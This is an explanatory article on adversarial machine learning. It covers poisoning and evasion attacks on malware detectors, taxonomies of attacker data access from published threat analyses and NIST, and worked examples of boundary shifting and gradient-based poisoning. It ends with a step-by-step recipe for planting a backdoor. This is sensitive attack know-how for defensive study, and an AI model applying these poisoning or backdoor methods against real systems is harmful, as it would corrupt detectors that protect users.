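# Levels of data access in adversarial machine learning

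## How data moves through a machine-learning system and where it can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and defences against those attacks. Two of its main subjects are poisoning and evasion. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, a criminal might upload doctored programs to a site where antivirus companies collect their training files. Evasion means changing an input to an already trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, a malware author might pad a malicious program with text from a harmless one until the detector no longer flags it.

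An attacker's options depend largely on which data they can reach. In a 2022 threat analysis of mobile networks, researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Deutsche Telekom distinguished six levels of data access. Most of these levels correspond to places in a data pipeline, the chain of steps that turns recorded data into a working model. Malware detection is a useful example because it has real attackers and researchers have published data from successive steps of its pipeline.

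### The path of one file

Suppose someone downloads a program and their security software has to decide whether it is safe to run. The software first measures the file. A static detector reads the file's bytes and header fields without running it, while a dynamic detector runs the file in a virtual machine and records its behaviour. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on static detectors, which many commercial products use to check files before they run. The security company controls very little at this point, because whoever wrote the file chose its contents.

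The detector was trained on earlier files, most of which also came from strangers. Users submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, and attackers can too. Security companies acquire these files and add smaller, vetted collections of their own. According to Severi and colleagues, these companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. In a large company, the files go into a data lake, a store for large amounts of unprocessed records. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists the data lake first among the fifteen components of a typical production system.

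*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of 3.2 million files. The raw record for each one includes the file itself and a scan report from VirusTotal, a platform that runs about 70 antivirus products on each submission. The report lists hashes that identify the file, the dates of its first submission and latest scan, and each product's verdict.

Fresh data then goes through validation, which in Bitton and colleagues' scheme checks for anomalies and for statistical shifts that could teach the model something false. Joyce and colleagues used simpler filters, dropping files over 100 megabytes, files whose status was unclear, and near-duplicates. They found near-duplicates by comparing each file's fingerprint with those of files already chosen from the same week, so a slightly altered copy that turned up a week later could still get in. Severi and colleagues point out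 that closer screening is expensive at this scale because it takes specialised staff and tools.

Most static detectors learn from features rather than from the file itself. Features are measurable properties of the file, extracted by code that the company's data scientists write, and the model bases its decision on them. EMBER2024 extracts them in two stages. The first function writes a readable record that includes how often each byte value occurs, what the header fields contain, whether the program's digital signature is self-signed, how recent its certificate is, and which of 76 telling strings or patterns appear in the file. The second function converts this record into a list of 2,568 numbers, called the feature vector, which is the model's only input.

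A production system keeps these values in a feature store, a database that several models can use. Bitton and colleagues note that the same store can feed experiments, retraining and live scoring, which prevents mismatches between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. But someone who can alter the store may be able to affect training and live decisions at once.

Each training file also needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. People can assign labels by hand, but software usually assigns them or helps. Joyce and colleagues based theirs on the antivirus verdicts. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if at least five products with no known business or data-sharing ties to one another flagged it. They discarded the files in between. They labelled files before making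 their final selection because they wanted equal numbers of malicious and benign files. The order of these steps therefore varies between pipelines.

Waiting before the second scan prevents some labeling errors. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no antivirus product flagged at first but that later qualified as malicious under their labeling rule. A company that applied the same rule on the first day would have labeled all of them benign and trained on the wrong labels.

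Training is the least exposed stage, since security companies prefer to run it in-house or at least on software they control. The learning algorithm takes the vectors and labels and produces a model file, which goes into a repository with its version number and settings. The company then tests the model on files that were not used in training. The basic model that Joyce and colleagues trained caught 94.48% of malicious test files at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of benign ones. The company may also run the new model alongside the old one on a small share of live traffic. Engineers then deploy whichever model performs better, a step called serving, and it scores the downloaded program. A monitoring component checks for signs that accuracy is falling.

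### Why retraining on live data adds exposure

Bitton and colleagues contrast this arrangement with a research pipeline, in which a data scientist takes a fixed dataset, runs every step by hand on one machine and delivers a trained model with a report. An attacker can poison the data in such a project only until someone freezes the dataset. A production pipeline draws on live data and runs each step automatically, because the company has to retrain often. Retraining is necessary because patterns in live data change until an old model no longer fits them, a problem known as concept drift.

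How fast this happens depends on what changes. The detectors of Joyce and colleagues, trained on 52 weeks of files, held up well over the following 12 weeks. They did worse on 75 malware families absent from the training data, scoring 0.8992, compared with more than 0.99 on the full test set. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding malicious files without false alarms. Some of the gap may reflect how rare malicious files were in the narrower test, which lowers the score by itself. Still, new families keep appearing, and a vendor that never retrained would fall behind.

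Each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to study the deployed model and prepare data for its successor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes three incidents of this kind. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016, because it updated itself from their conversations. Attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, someone submitted many slightly different versions of one ransomware program. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that a tool that rewrites program code produced these versions, and that some were labelled as part of the ransomware family even though they would not run. A detector trained on them would have learned to recognise the family partly from broken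 files.

An evasion attack can also poison a model that is later retrained. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes this risk in systems that learn continuously from the data they see. If malicious traffic gets past such a system, the system may record it as legitimate and learn from it, which makes the next attempt harder to catch. The paper still classes this as evasion because the poisoning is usually a by-product and depends on the evasion succeeding first.

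Automation also makes the system easier to attack, because it adds data stores and services to break into and no data scientist checks the records between steps. Retraining does help the defender if the system learns only from recent data, because poisoned records eventually drop out and the attacker has to keep supplying new ones.

### Terms for attacks and attackers

A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model errs only on inputs that carry a pattern chosen by the attacker. For example, the attacker plants an odd combination of header values in many harmless programs, waits for a vendor to train on them, and then puts the same combination into malware. Severi and colleagues state the aim formally. Let F be the detector that honest training would have produced and F<sub>b</sub> the backdoored one, with an output of 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. The attacker wants F<sub>b</sub>(x)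 = F(x) on any ordinary file x, and F<sub>b</sub>(x<sub>b</sub>) = 0 on a malicious file x<sub>b</sub> that carries the pattern, although F(x<sub>b</sub>) = 1. The first condition makes a backdoor hard to notice, because ordinary accuracy tests give normal results. The attacker must also alter both the training data and, later, the input.

In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still has a label that an honest labeller would give it. The doctored programs in the previous example qualify because they are harmless and antivirus engines correctly label them benign. Severi and colleagues regard clean-label poisoning as the only practical route into a malware detector's training data, since an outsider does not control the engines that assign the labels.

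Attackers often prepare an attack on a surrogate model, which they train to stand in for the target. A malware author, for example, could train one on EMBER2024 and test files against it in private. This is useful because of transferability, the tendency of an attack prepared on one model to work on another trained for the same task. A file that evades the author's surrogate has a fair chance of evading a commercial detector, even if the vendor trained on different data.

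White-box attacks use knowledge of the model's internals. For example, an attacker might extract the detector from an installed copy of the product and read its decision rules. Black-box attacks are made without that knowledge, as when a malware author sees only whether the product blocks a file. Definitions of "white-box" vary. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, whereas Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, apply it to an attacker who has some information about the model or its training data.

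Query access is the ability to send inputs to the model and see either its scores or only its decisions. An online scanning service that returns "93% likely malicious" reveals more than one that returns "blocked", because the score shows whether a small change to the file made it look less malicious to the model. Rosenberg and colleagues classify attacks that use scores as "gray-box", an intermediate class, while Vassilev and colleagues classify them as black-box. Queries can cost money, and many from one computer may look suspicious, so attackers try to send few.

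### Knowing, reading and writing

"Access to the data" can mean that an attacker knows a fact about the data, can read it, or can write to it. Writing covers adding, changing and deleting records.

An attacker can learn about a target without any contact with its systems. For example, if a vendor announces that it trains on EMBER2024, anyone can find out how many files the training set contains and how it defines "malicious". Bitton and colleagues therefore list what an attacker knows separately from what the attacker can access. The knowledge list runs from a general idea of the task, through the statistical properties of the data, to the exact training set and the transformations that produced it.

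Reading means having the records themselves, and it matters where in the pipeline they come from. Joyce and colleagues released feature vectors and labels but could not release the original files, so the public dataset contains only the processed form. They did publish code that VirusTotal customers can use to download the files. Papernot and colleagues describe simply reading the training data as the weakest attack on the training phase. The attacker can use the data to build a surrogate model, but neither reading the data nor editing a private copy changes the target.

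An attacker can influence the target system by adding to its data, without being able to read that data. For example, someone who uploads a doctored program to a threat-intelligence platform may add to a vendor's training set without seeing any of it.

Even careful work often uses the word "access" without distinguishing reading from writing. Bitton and colleagues define training data access as access to the dataset used for training, without saying whether the attacker can read it or write to it. They cite it both for poisoning, where they state that the attacker must be able to write to the dataset, and for data theft, where reading is enough. Rosenberg and colleagues are more explicit and grade an attacker's access to the training set in four steps.

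| Access to the training set | What the attacker can do | Example with a malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing with the set itself | A malware author tries out files on the finished product |
| Read | See all or part of the set | An intruder copies the vendor's feature vectors |
| Add | Put in new examples | An outsider uploads programs that the vendor later acquires |
| Modify | Change existing examples, in all their features or only some, such as the label | An intruder in the vendor's database relabels malware as benign |

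Poisoning requires the ability to add or modify data. Evasion is possible at every step, even the first, and read access mainly makes it easier to prepare. The steps do not form a strict ladder, because an uploader may be able to add data but not read it. Deletion has no step of its own, although Papernot and colleagues include the removal of training points among the ways to poison a model. The scale also does not record where in the system an attacker acts. An outsider who uploads a program and an intruder who inserts a finished vector into the feature store both count as "add", but the uploaded program must get through validation, extraction and labelling before the model learns anything from it.

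## The six levels of access and how they are ordered

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis in Open Radio Access Networks* (Bitton, Avraham and colleagues, 2022) defines the six levels for open radio access networks, a new kind of mobile network that connects phones to an operator through hardware and software from several vendors. These networks also run learned models. For example, models predict the quality of service a phone would get in each nearby cell and help choose the cell that should serve it. Habler, Bitton and colleagues published a journal version in 2025, *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation in Open Radio Access Network*.

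The 2022 analysis, like the 2021 one, lists access and knowledge separately. In the table below, codes beginning with ACD stand for access to data, and those beginning with AKD stand for knowledge of data.

| Level of access | What the attacker has | Closest level of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data access (ACD1) | Access to the processed dataset on the machine that trains the model, including the exact samples and features | AKD1: knows all or part of the training data, including the transformations that produced it |
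| Feature data access (ACD2) | Access to the raw dataset and to the functions that turn it into features | AKD2: knows which raw data and which transformations the operator uses |
| Raw data access (ACD3) | Access to the raw data that the training machine draws on | AKD3: knows which raw data the operator uses, but not the transformations |
| Sensor data access (ACD4) | The ability to manipulate what a phone sends, through the phone itself or the data that leaves it | None |
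| Labelled data access (ACD5) | The ability to change the labels of training examples | None |
| Surrogate data access (ACD6) | A separate dataset with similar characteristics and a similar distribution | AKD4: knows the statistical properties of the training data |

An attacker with access usually also has the matching knowledge, but can have the knowledge without the access. The two correspond least closely in the last row, where knowing that a tenth of a vendor's files are malicious is much less useful than having a hundred thousand similar files to train on. Bitton and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe attacks prepared on a surrogate model, citing AKD4 both for knowing the properties of the data and for having the reference dataset.

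### The 2021 list

The six levels are based on the 2021 analysis of production systems, in which Bitton and colleagues list eleven kinds of access. Five concern the whole pipeline, the deployed model, its predictions, queries that return scores, and queries that return only decisions. The other six concern raw, training, labelled, validation, surrogate and sensor data. The 2022 list drops validation data and adds feature data, so there are still six data levels.

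The addition separates two attackers that the older list groups together. One has a copy of a security company's raw files, and the other also has the code that extracts features from them. Only the second attacker can work out the exact features the model will receive.

None of the six levels covers access to validation data, which in the 2021 sense is the dataset a company uses to check a model it has already trained. A poisoning attack on a careful company has to get past this check. An attacker who can read the validation data can see which errors the check would catch, and one who can write to it can remove the examples that would expose a poisoned model.

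### Who has which level

Bitton and colleagues assign levels to the parties who build, supply or use the network. They do not assume that insiders are malicious, since an outsider could also get in through a supplier's compromised software. For each party, their table gives the capability that is hardest to obtain. These are some of its entries:

| Party | Data access | Access to the model's outputs |
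|---|---|---|
| Phone user | Sensor data | Decisions |
| Application developer, if the application collects data | Raw data | None listed |
| Application developer, if the application prepares data | Feature data | None listed |
| Application developer, if the application trains the model | Training data | None listed |
| Hardware provider | Training data | Scores |
| Outside data or model provider | Sensor data | Decisions |

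The phone user can change how their own phone behaves, and they notice the model's decisions when the network moves the phone from one cell to another. An application developer controls only the software container that runs their application, so their level depends on what the application does. The hardware provider gets the highest level under the simplifying assumption that one company supplies all the hardware and can compromise any software running on it.

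An infrastructure developer's access can also rise by two levels when the operator moves the training machine, even if the compromised code stays the same. For someone who wrote the software in the base station's central and distributed units, the table lists raw data access in three of the five ways of deploying a model, feature data access in one and training data access in one. The deployments differ in the type of learning and in how quickly the network needs an answer.

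The last row conflicts with the analysis's own text, which assumes that an outside data or model provider fully knows and controls the training set, the training process and the model. The table lists no more capability for this provider than for a phone user. The table is supposed to give the capability that is hardest to obtain, so the row can't be a partial list that leaves out the stronger one.

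The text is probably right. A second table in the analysis, which matches attacks to the parties who could carry them out, lists white-box poisoning for the outside provider but not for the phone user. That attack requires write access to the training set and full knowledge of the model. The provider's entries in the first table are also identical to the phone user's in the row above, which suggests a copying error.

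Even the corrected entry would be too broad, because the category covers data suppliers, labellers and firms that verify data or models. A supplier of raw records may never see the finished training set, and a labelling contractor may control only the labels.

The table of parties doesn't list anyone as having labelled or surrogate data access. But a labelling contractor plainly has labelled data access, and according to the same analysis, an attacker could collect samples of network data with their own smartphones. The table omits these cases because it names only each party's hardest capability, which works only if all the levels follow a single order, and labelled and surrogate data access don't fit into one.

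### Which level includes which

Bitton and colleagues describe the capabilities as a partially ordered set, meaning that some pairs can be ranked and others can't. A reasonable test for ranking one level above another is whether it lets an attacker do everything the other does. Only one pair can be ranked from the definitions alone. Feature data access ranks above raw data access because it consists of the raw data plus the functions. How the other pairs rank depends on what the attacker wants to do.

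An attacker who only wants to read data to prepare an attack can compute the feature vectors from the raw files and the extraction functions. With the labels and a list of the files that the company kept, they could rebuild the training set. When extraction discards information, as it does in EMBER2024, they can't reconstruct a program from its feature vector. Feature data access is therefore worth more than training data access for reading, although the levels are numbered as if the opposite were true. The knowledge levels partly avoid this problem because AKD1 includes the transformations by definition.

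For an attacker with read access, neither raw data nor training data ranks above the other, because the raw files don't include the company's features and the training vectors don't include the raw files. An attacker who can get labels could use either as a surrogate dataset, so surrogate data access ranks below both.

The order changes for an attacker who wants to write data. Someone who can write to the training set can insert any vector, including one that no real file would produce. Someone who can write to the raw data can insert only vectors that cleaning and extraction can produce. A phone user or someone who uploads files is more limited still, because they can add only what their own devices or files produce. Training data access therefore includes raw data access, which includes sensor data access.

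This ranking holds for a single round of training. If the company rebuilds its training set from the raw data each month, an edit to the processed set disappears at the next rebuild, while a poisoned raw record stays. The poisoned record may also reach other models that use the same data lake.

The definition of feature data access doesn't specify whether the attacker can change the feature functions or only read them. Reading them adds little to what an attacker who can modify raw data can already do. An attacker who can also change the functions can alter every record at once, and may be able to alter live inputs too if the same code prepares data for training and for use.

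Sensor data access is the weakest of the six levels for poisoning, but it is essential for evasion because it is the only level that directly lets the attacker change a live input. Editing last month's training records, for example, does not change the file that a user downloads today.

Label access doesn't fit into this order. An attacker who can add raw records can't necessarily choose their labels, and one who can change labels can't alter the files, so neither level includes the other. Training data access would include label access if the labels were in the same file as the features and the attacker could edit the whole file, as Rosenberg and colleagues assume in the last step of their scale. But many systems create and store labels separately.

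| What the attacker wants to do | How the levels rank |
|---|---|
| Read data to prepare an attack | Feature data above training data and raw data, which have no ranking between them; surrogate data below both |
| Change what the next model learns from | Training data above raw data, and raw data above sensor data; feature data equal to raw data if the functions are read-only; labels separate; surrogate data gives nothing |
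| Change a live input | Sensor data, or feature data if the attacker can alter functions that also process live inputs |

Part of the difficulty is that the definitions use "access" in different senses. Sensor and labelled data access mean the ability to write data, surrogate data access means having a dataset to read, and the remaining definitions don't specify reading or writing. This affects how the levels apply to actual attacks. For example, the 2022 analysis lists labelled data access as a requirement for one evasion attack that relies on a surrogate model. This presumably means the ability to read labels, because the attacker needs them to train the surrogate and has no use for changing the target's training labels.

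Both analyses are clearer where they apply the levels in a practical tool. The 2022 risk questionnaire covers how easily an attacker could "manipulate" sensor data, training data, features or labels. It also covers how easily they could "obtain" surrogate data or samples of the training data, so training data appears under both verbs.

In 2021 Bitton and colleagues also wrote their capabilities as rules for MulVAL, a program that works out how an intruder could move through a computer system. The rules can specify whether access means reading or writing, and whether it is limited or full. The rule for black-box poisoning through a surrogate model requires:

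- full knowledge of the task and full access to a surrogate dataset
- limited write access to the training data
- limited write access to the labels, as a separate condition
- continuous retraining of the target
- a limited ability to send it queries, so that the attacker can use the result

The rule also requires that the target be vulnerable to both poisoning and transferred attacks. It lists write access to the training data and write access to the labels as separate requirements, so under this rule one evidently doesn't include the other. The rule also combines surrogate data, which the attacker reads, with training data, which the attacker changes.

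### A worked example

A small detector shows how much these distinctions can matter. Suppose that it gives each file one score and has learned from six files. The benign ones score 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2, and the malicious ones score 7, 8 and 9, with a mean of 8. The detector puts its boundary midway between the two means:

boundary = (mean benign score + mean malicious score) / 2 = (2 + 8) / 2 = 5

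Files that score below the boundary pass. The attacker has to raise the boundary above 6 to get a malicious file that scores 6 to pass. The table shows the results of several attempts to poison the detector.

| Access | What the attacker changes | New boundary | Does the file pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds one point at 11, labelled benign | 6.125 | Yes |
| Labels | Relabels 7 as benign | 5.875 | No |
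| Labels | Relabels 7 and 8 as benign | 6.6 | Yes |
| Labels | Relabels 8 and 9 as benign | 5.8 | No |
| Raw data, with scores capped at 10 | Adds one high-scoring record, which the system labels benign | 6 | No |
| Raw data, with scores capped at 10 | Adds two such records | 6.6 | Yes |
| Raw data, with scores capped at 10 | Adds 100 such records, which an honest labeller marks malicious | 5.97 | No |

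With write access to the training data, the attacker can choose both the score and the label. Adding one benign point with score *x* changes the benign mean to (6 + *x*) / 4 and leaves the malicious mean at 8. The boundary then exceeds 6 whenever *x* is more than 10. If the attacker can also modify existing points, they don't need such an extreme value, because changing the benign file's score from 1 to 8 moves the boundary to about 6.17.

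An attacker who controls only the labels can't change the scores, and changing a single label is not enough. Relabelling 7 as benign moves the boundary furthest, because it raises the benign mean to 3.25 and, by removing the lowest malicious score, raises the malicious mean to 8.5. Relabelling 9 raises the benign mean more but lowers the malicious mean, so the boundary reaches only 5.625.

Which labels the attacker changes also matters when they can change two. An attacker who can write labels but can't read the scores might pick 8 and 9, since both files are clearly malicious, and fail, even though picking 7 and 8 would have succeeded. Labelled data access, as defined, doesn't guarantee that the attacker can see the features.

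Now suppose preprocessing caps every score at 10. An attacker with raw data access submits a record that should score 11, as in the successful attack on the training data. The system reduces the score to 10, the boundary lands exactly on 6, and the file still does not pass. An attacker with feature data access has the same power to add records, but would have seen the cap in the code and succeeded by submitting two records.

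The outcomes of these attempts on the raw data depend on the system labelling the new records benign. If an honest labeller marks them malicious, they can raise the malicious mean towards 10, but it never reaches 10 because the original scores of 7, 8 and 9 still count. The benign mean stays at 2, so the boundary always remains below (2 + 10) / 2 = 6, however many records the attacker adds. Without the cap, seven correctly labelled malicious records at 11 would move the boundary to 6.05.

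The attacker's way round an honest labeller is clean-label poisoning. They need harmless programs that score high, so that the benign label is correct but the benign mean still rises. If they add *n* programs with score *x*, they need

(6 + *nx*) / (3 + *n*) > 4, which simplifies to *n*(*x* − 4) > 6

Two harmless programs at 10 would be enough, as would three at 7. A program at 4 or below never helps. Severi and colleagues worked on a similar task with real malware detectors, but they wanted to plant a backdoor, while this attacker wants to move the whole boundary.

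In this example, someone who can only upload files has sensor data access, since they control what the system measures but not what it stores. They could try the same clean-label attack, subject to the same cap and labeller. More simply, if they can alter the malicious file so that it scores 4.9, it passes the original detector without any poisoning.

To do that, they need to know roughly where the boundary lies, and a surrogate dataset can help or mislead them. Suppose the attacker's own benign files score 2, 3 and 4, and their malicious files score 8, 9 and 10. Their surrogate model puts the boundary at 6, so they lower the file's score from 6 to 5.9. The real detector's boundary is at 5, so it still catches the file. If the benign files instead score 0, 1 and 2 and the malicious ones 6, 7 and 8, the surrogate boundary is 4. The attacker lowers the score to 3.9 and succeeds, but they have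 changed it by 2.1 points when 1.1 would have been enough. For a malware author, a larger change can mean more work and a greater risk of breaking the program.

The surrogate is off by one point in both cases, but the attack fails in only one of them. An attacker who is unsure of their surrogate therefore has a reason to make a larger change than the surrogate predicts is necessary.

Access to labels and access to raw data can't be ranked on one scale, so two weak attackers can be stronger together than either is alone. Relabelling 7 fails on its own, and so does adding one record capped at 10. But if a labeller relabels 7 and a data supplier adds a record of 10 that is labelled benign, the benign mean becomes 4.6, the malicious mean becomes 8.5 and the boundary rises to 6.55. A single rank for each attacker would not predict this. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*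 (2026) allows for such cases by describing an attacker as a tuple of seven sets, which cover objectives, capabilities, knowledge and access, and by defining an operation that combines two attackers into one.

### Comparison with NIST's taxonomy

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers much of the same material but doesn't divide the pipeline into levels. For predictive systems, which classify or forecast rather than generate text or images, it lists six attacker capabilities: training data control, label limit, testing data control, query access, model control and source code control.

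Training data control means inserting or modifying training samples. It combines the training, feature, raw and sensor data levels that the 2022 analysis separates. This is simpler and often sufficient, since many experiments start from a finished dataset and have no earlier steps to attack. But it doesn't distinguish an attacker who writes 11 into the detector's training set from one whose raw record comes out as 10, even though only one of them succeeds.

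Testing data control means changing the inputs that a deployed model receives. Unlike the 2022 levels, NIST's taxonomy separates this from training data control. Under the 2022 levels, a phone user who sends false readings has sensor data access, whether the readings influence today's decision, next month's training set or both. NIST's division makes it easier to describe backdoors, which require both kinds of control.

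Label limit is a restriction on the attacker that marks whether they control the labels of the samples they poison. Ordinary poisoning assumes that they do, and clean-label poisoning assumes that they don't. Labelled data access in the 2022 analysis is broader, since it covers the labels of training examples in general. The attacker who relabels file 7 in the worked example hasn't supplied that file or changed its score. Under NIST's scheme, this attacker counts only as someone who modifies training samples without a label limit, and so does someone who can rewrite the whole dataset.

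In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues treat read access to data as part of what the attacker knows, which they classify as white-box, gray-box or black-box. They note that this access can be crucial for strong white-box attacks even when the attacker can't change anything. One of their gray-box attackers has data with the same distribution as the training data and knows how the system represents features. In the 2022 scheme, this attacker would have surrogate data access and know the transformations. Vassilev and colleagues describe knowing the features as an important assumption in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, because systems there often extract features before training.

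*FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, similarly groups surrogate data with the attacker's knowledge and puts the manipulation of training data and labels elsewhere. This arrangement is arguably more consistent, since a surrogate dataset belongs to the attacker and gives no access to the target.

The other NIST capabilities involve more than access to data. The 2022 analysis lists the equivalent of query access under model access and distinguishes scores from decisions. Model control means changing the model's parameters, for example by sending malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model. Source code control means changing the learning algorithm or a library it depends on. In the worked example, someone with source code control could make the detector place its boundary three quarters of the way from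 the benign mean to the malicious mean. This would move the boundary to 6.5 and let the file pass without changing any score or label in the training set.

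## Training data: writing to the set the model learns from

An attacker who can write to the training set bypasses the cleaning, feature extraction and labelling that a raw record must go through. In the pipeline that Habler and colleagues describe, the training host both trains each model and validates it before deployment, so an intruder on that host may be able to interfere with the validation as well as the data.

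### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

In the small detector described earlier, the attacker could work out a good poisoned point by hand, because each extra unit of score on an added benign point raised the boundary by an eighth. Models with thousands of parameters need a general method. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write the attacker's task as two nested problems:

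choose D<sub>p</sub> to maximise W(D′, θ\*)

where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D<sub>tr</sub> ∪ D<sub>p</sub>, θ)

- D<sub>tr</sub> is the clean training set, and D<sub>p</sub> is the set of points that the attacker adds.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training data.
- θ\* is the set of parameters that training produces from the clean and poisoned points together.
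- D′ is a clean dataset on which the attacker measures the damage, and W is the measure of damage.

The first line is the outer problem, where the attacker looks for the points that make the trained model as bad as possible. The second line, the inner problem, is ordinary training. The poisoned points affect W only through θ\*, so the attacker has to predict how they will change the result of the defender's training.

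Different choices of W describe different aims. If W is the average error on clean data, the attacker wants the model to fail in general. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) also considers an attacker who wants the model to read handwritten 8s as 3s. That attacker relabels a set of 8s as 3s and looks for training points that minimize the model's loss on this set.

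The attacker needs write access to insert the poisoned data D<sub>p</sub> and read access to know the training data D<sub>tr</sub>. Without read access, they can use a similar dataset of their own as a substitute for D<sub>tr</sub>.

### One gradient step

Attackers usually solve the outer problem by gradient ascent. They start from a poisoned point, find the small change to it that would do the most damage, make that change and retrain the model.

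Take a model with a single weight *w* that predicts *wx* for an input *x*. The clean training points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), so honest training gives *w* = 1. The attacker adds a point (*x*<sub>c</sub>, 0) and can choose *x*<sub>c</sub> anywhere between 0 and 2. They measure damage on a clean point (1, 1), where W = (*w* − 1)². Training minimises the sum of squared errors, which gives

*w* = 5 / (5 + *x*<sub>c</sub>²)

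Starting at *x*<sub>c</sub> = 1, the poisoned weight is 0.833 and W is 0.028. The chain rule splits the effect of moving *x*<sub>c</sub> into two parts:

dW/d*x*<sub>c</sub> = dW/d*w* × d*w*/d*x*<sub>c</sub>

The first part is easy: 2(*w* − 1) = −0.333. The second part is the response of training to the poisoned point. Here the attacker could differentiate the formula for *w*, but most models have no such formula. Jagielski and colleagues instead use the fact that the slope of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters. If the slope has to stay at zero while *x*<sub>c</sub> moves, then

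d*w*/d*x*<sub>c</sub> = −(∂²L/∂*x*<sub>c</sub>∂*w*) / (∂²L/∂*w*²) = −3.333 / 12 = −0.278

The product is positive (0.093), so the attacker should increase *x*<sub>c</sub>. Moving it to 1.5 and retraining gives *w* = 0.690 and W = 0.096, more than three times the earlier damage. Further steps take *x*<sub>c</sub> to its limit of 2, where W is 0.198. If a step overshoots the permitted range, the attacker moves the point back to the nearest permitted value.

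### Why this is costly for large models

With one weight, the attacker divides by a single number, 12. With *p* parameters, the attacker instead has to invert a *p*-by-*p* matrix of second derivatives. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that storing this matrix takes memory that grows with *p*², and inverting it takes time that grows with *p*³. For a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries. The attacker also has to retrain after every step, and the zero-slope condition holds only if training is almost complete.

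One remedy is to avoid building the matrix, since the attacker needs only its products with certain vectors. The attacker can estimate each product from two gradients of the training loss taken at slightly different parameters. The conjugate gradient method then uses these products to solve the equations step by step. This saves memory and time but still requires training the model almost to completion.

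Muñoz-González and colleagues removed that requirement. They trained the model for a limited number of steps and differentiated through those steps, working backwards from the last. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so their method recomputes them by running gradient descent in reverse. They used 200 steps for a small neural network and 80 to 100 for simpler models.

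This was the first attack to optimise poisoned points directly against neural networks. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data in a spam dataset, the attack raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a neural network to as much as 25%. In the digit experiment, poisoning less than 4% of the points raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%. The spam models learned from only 100 clean emails and the network had one hidden layer of 10 units, so these results show that the method works but are little evidence of how it would affect networks of today's size.

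### Attacks on classifiers and regression models

The gradient method had already worked on support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained these models to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0). Each training set had 100 images. The attack copied an image from one class, gave it the other class's label and adjusted its pixels by gradient ascent, using 500 further images to measure the damage.

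In the reported runs, one added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label of a random image did much less harm. The adjusted images also came to look more like the class on their false label. For example, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

One image was about 1% of the training data, and results varied widely between runs. The attacker also knew the whole training set, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic but defend as a way to measure the worst case.

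Jagielski and colleagues applied the approach to linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, so the attacker can adjust the answer attached to each poisoned point as well as its features. The researchers tested four kinds of regression on data about drug doses, loans and house prices, with poisoned points making up 4% to 20% of the training set.

Poisoning did more damage when the attacker could also choose the answers. On house prices at 20% poison, an attack adapted from earlier work on classifiers produced a mean squared error of 0.054. An attack that also adjusted the answers, and measured its success on held-out data, produced an error of 0.369. In the worst case across all the experiments, poisoning multiplied a model's original error by 155.7.

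The drug was warfarin, which prevents blood clots and needs careful dosing. With 20% poisoning, the recommended dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, at least 139% for half and at least 359% for a tenth. Some of these figures appear as averages in the paper's text, but its table lists them as quantiles, so they are minimums. With 8% poisoning, the dose still changed by at least 75% for half of patients.

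### Changing which features the model uses

Poisoning can also affect which features a model relies on. Many training procedures keep only the most useful features, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked this step in detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors' features were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. The researchers attacked LASSO, among other methods. LASSO is a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

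One study trained each detector on 300 files and compared the 30 highest-ranked keywords before and after poisoning. Its similarity score is 1 when the two lists match and 0 when they overlap only as much as chance would predict, which is about eight keywords for lists of 30 drawn from 114. LASSO's score fell to about zero with less than 5% poison, and its error rose from 2% to 20% after the addition of 75 poisoned files, which made up 20% of the enlarged training set.

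Ridge regression, which spreads weight over more features, held up better. Xiao and colleagues argue that methods keeping few features are easier to mislead, although people often choose them because they cope well with random noise.

They also conclude that the attacker can control feature selection almost at will. But a score near zero shows only that the attack scrambled the list of selected features, since the attacker did not choose the replacements. An attacker who could choose them could make a detector depend on keywords that are easy to add to a malicious file, which would make later evasion easier.

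### Planting a backdoor

The attacks so far harm the model's performance on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. To plant a simple one, the attacker

1. chooses a pattern, such as a small sticker or a short sound, and a target label
2. copies some training examples and adds the pattern to each
3. gives the copies the target label and inserts them into the training set
4. waits for the defender to train and deploy the model
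5. adds the pattern to an input that they want the model to get wrong.

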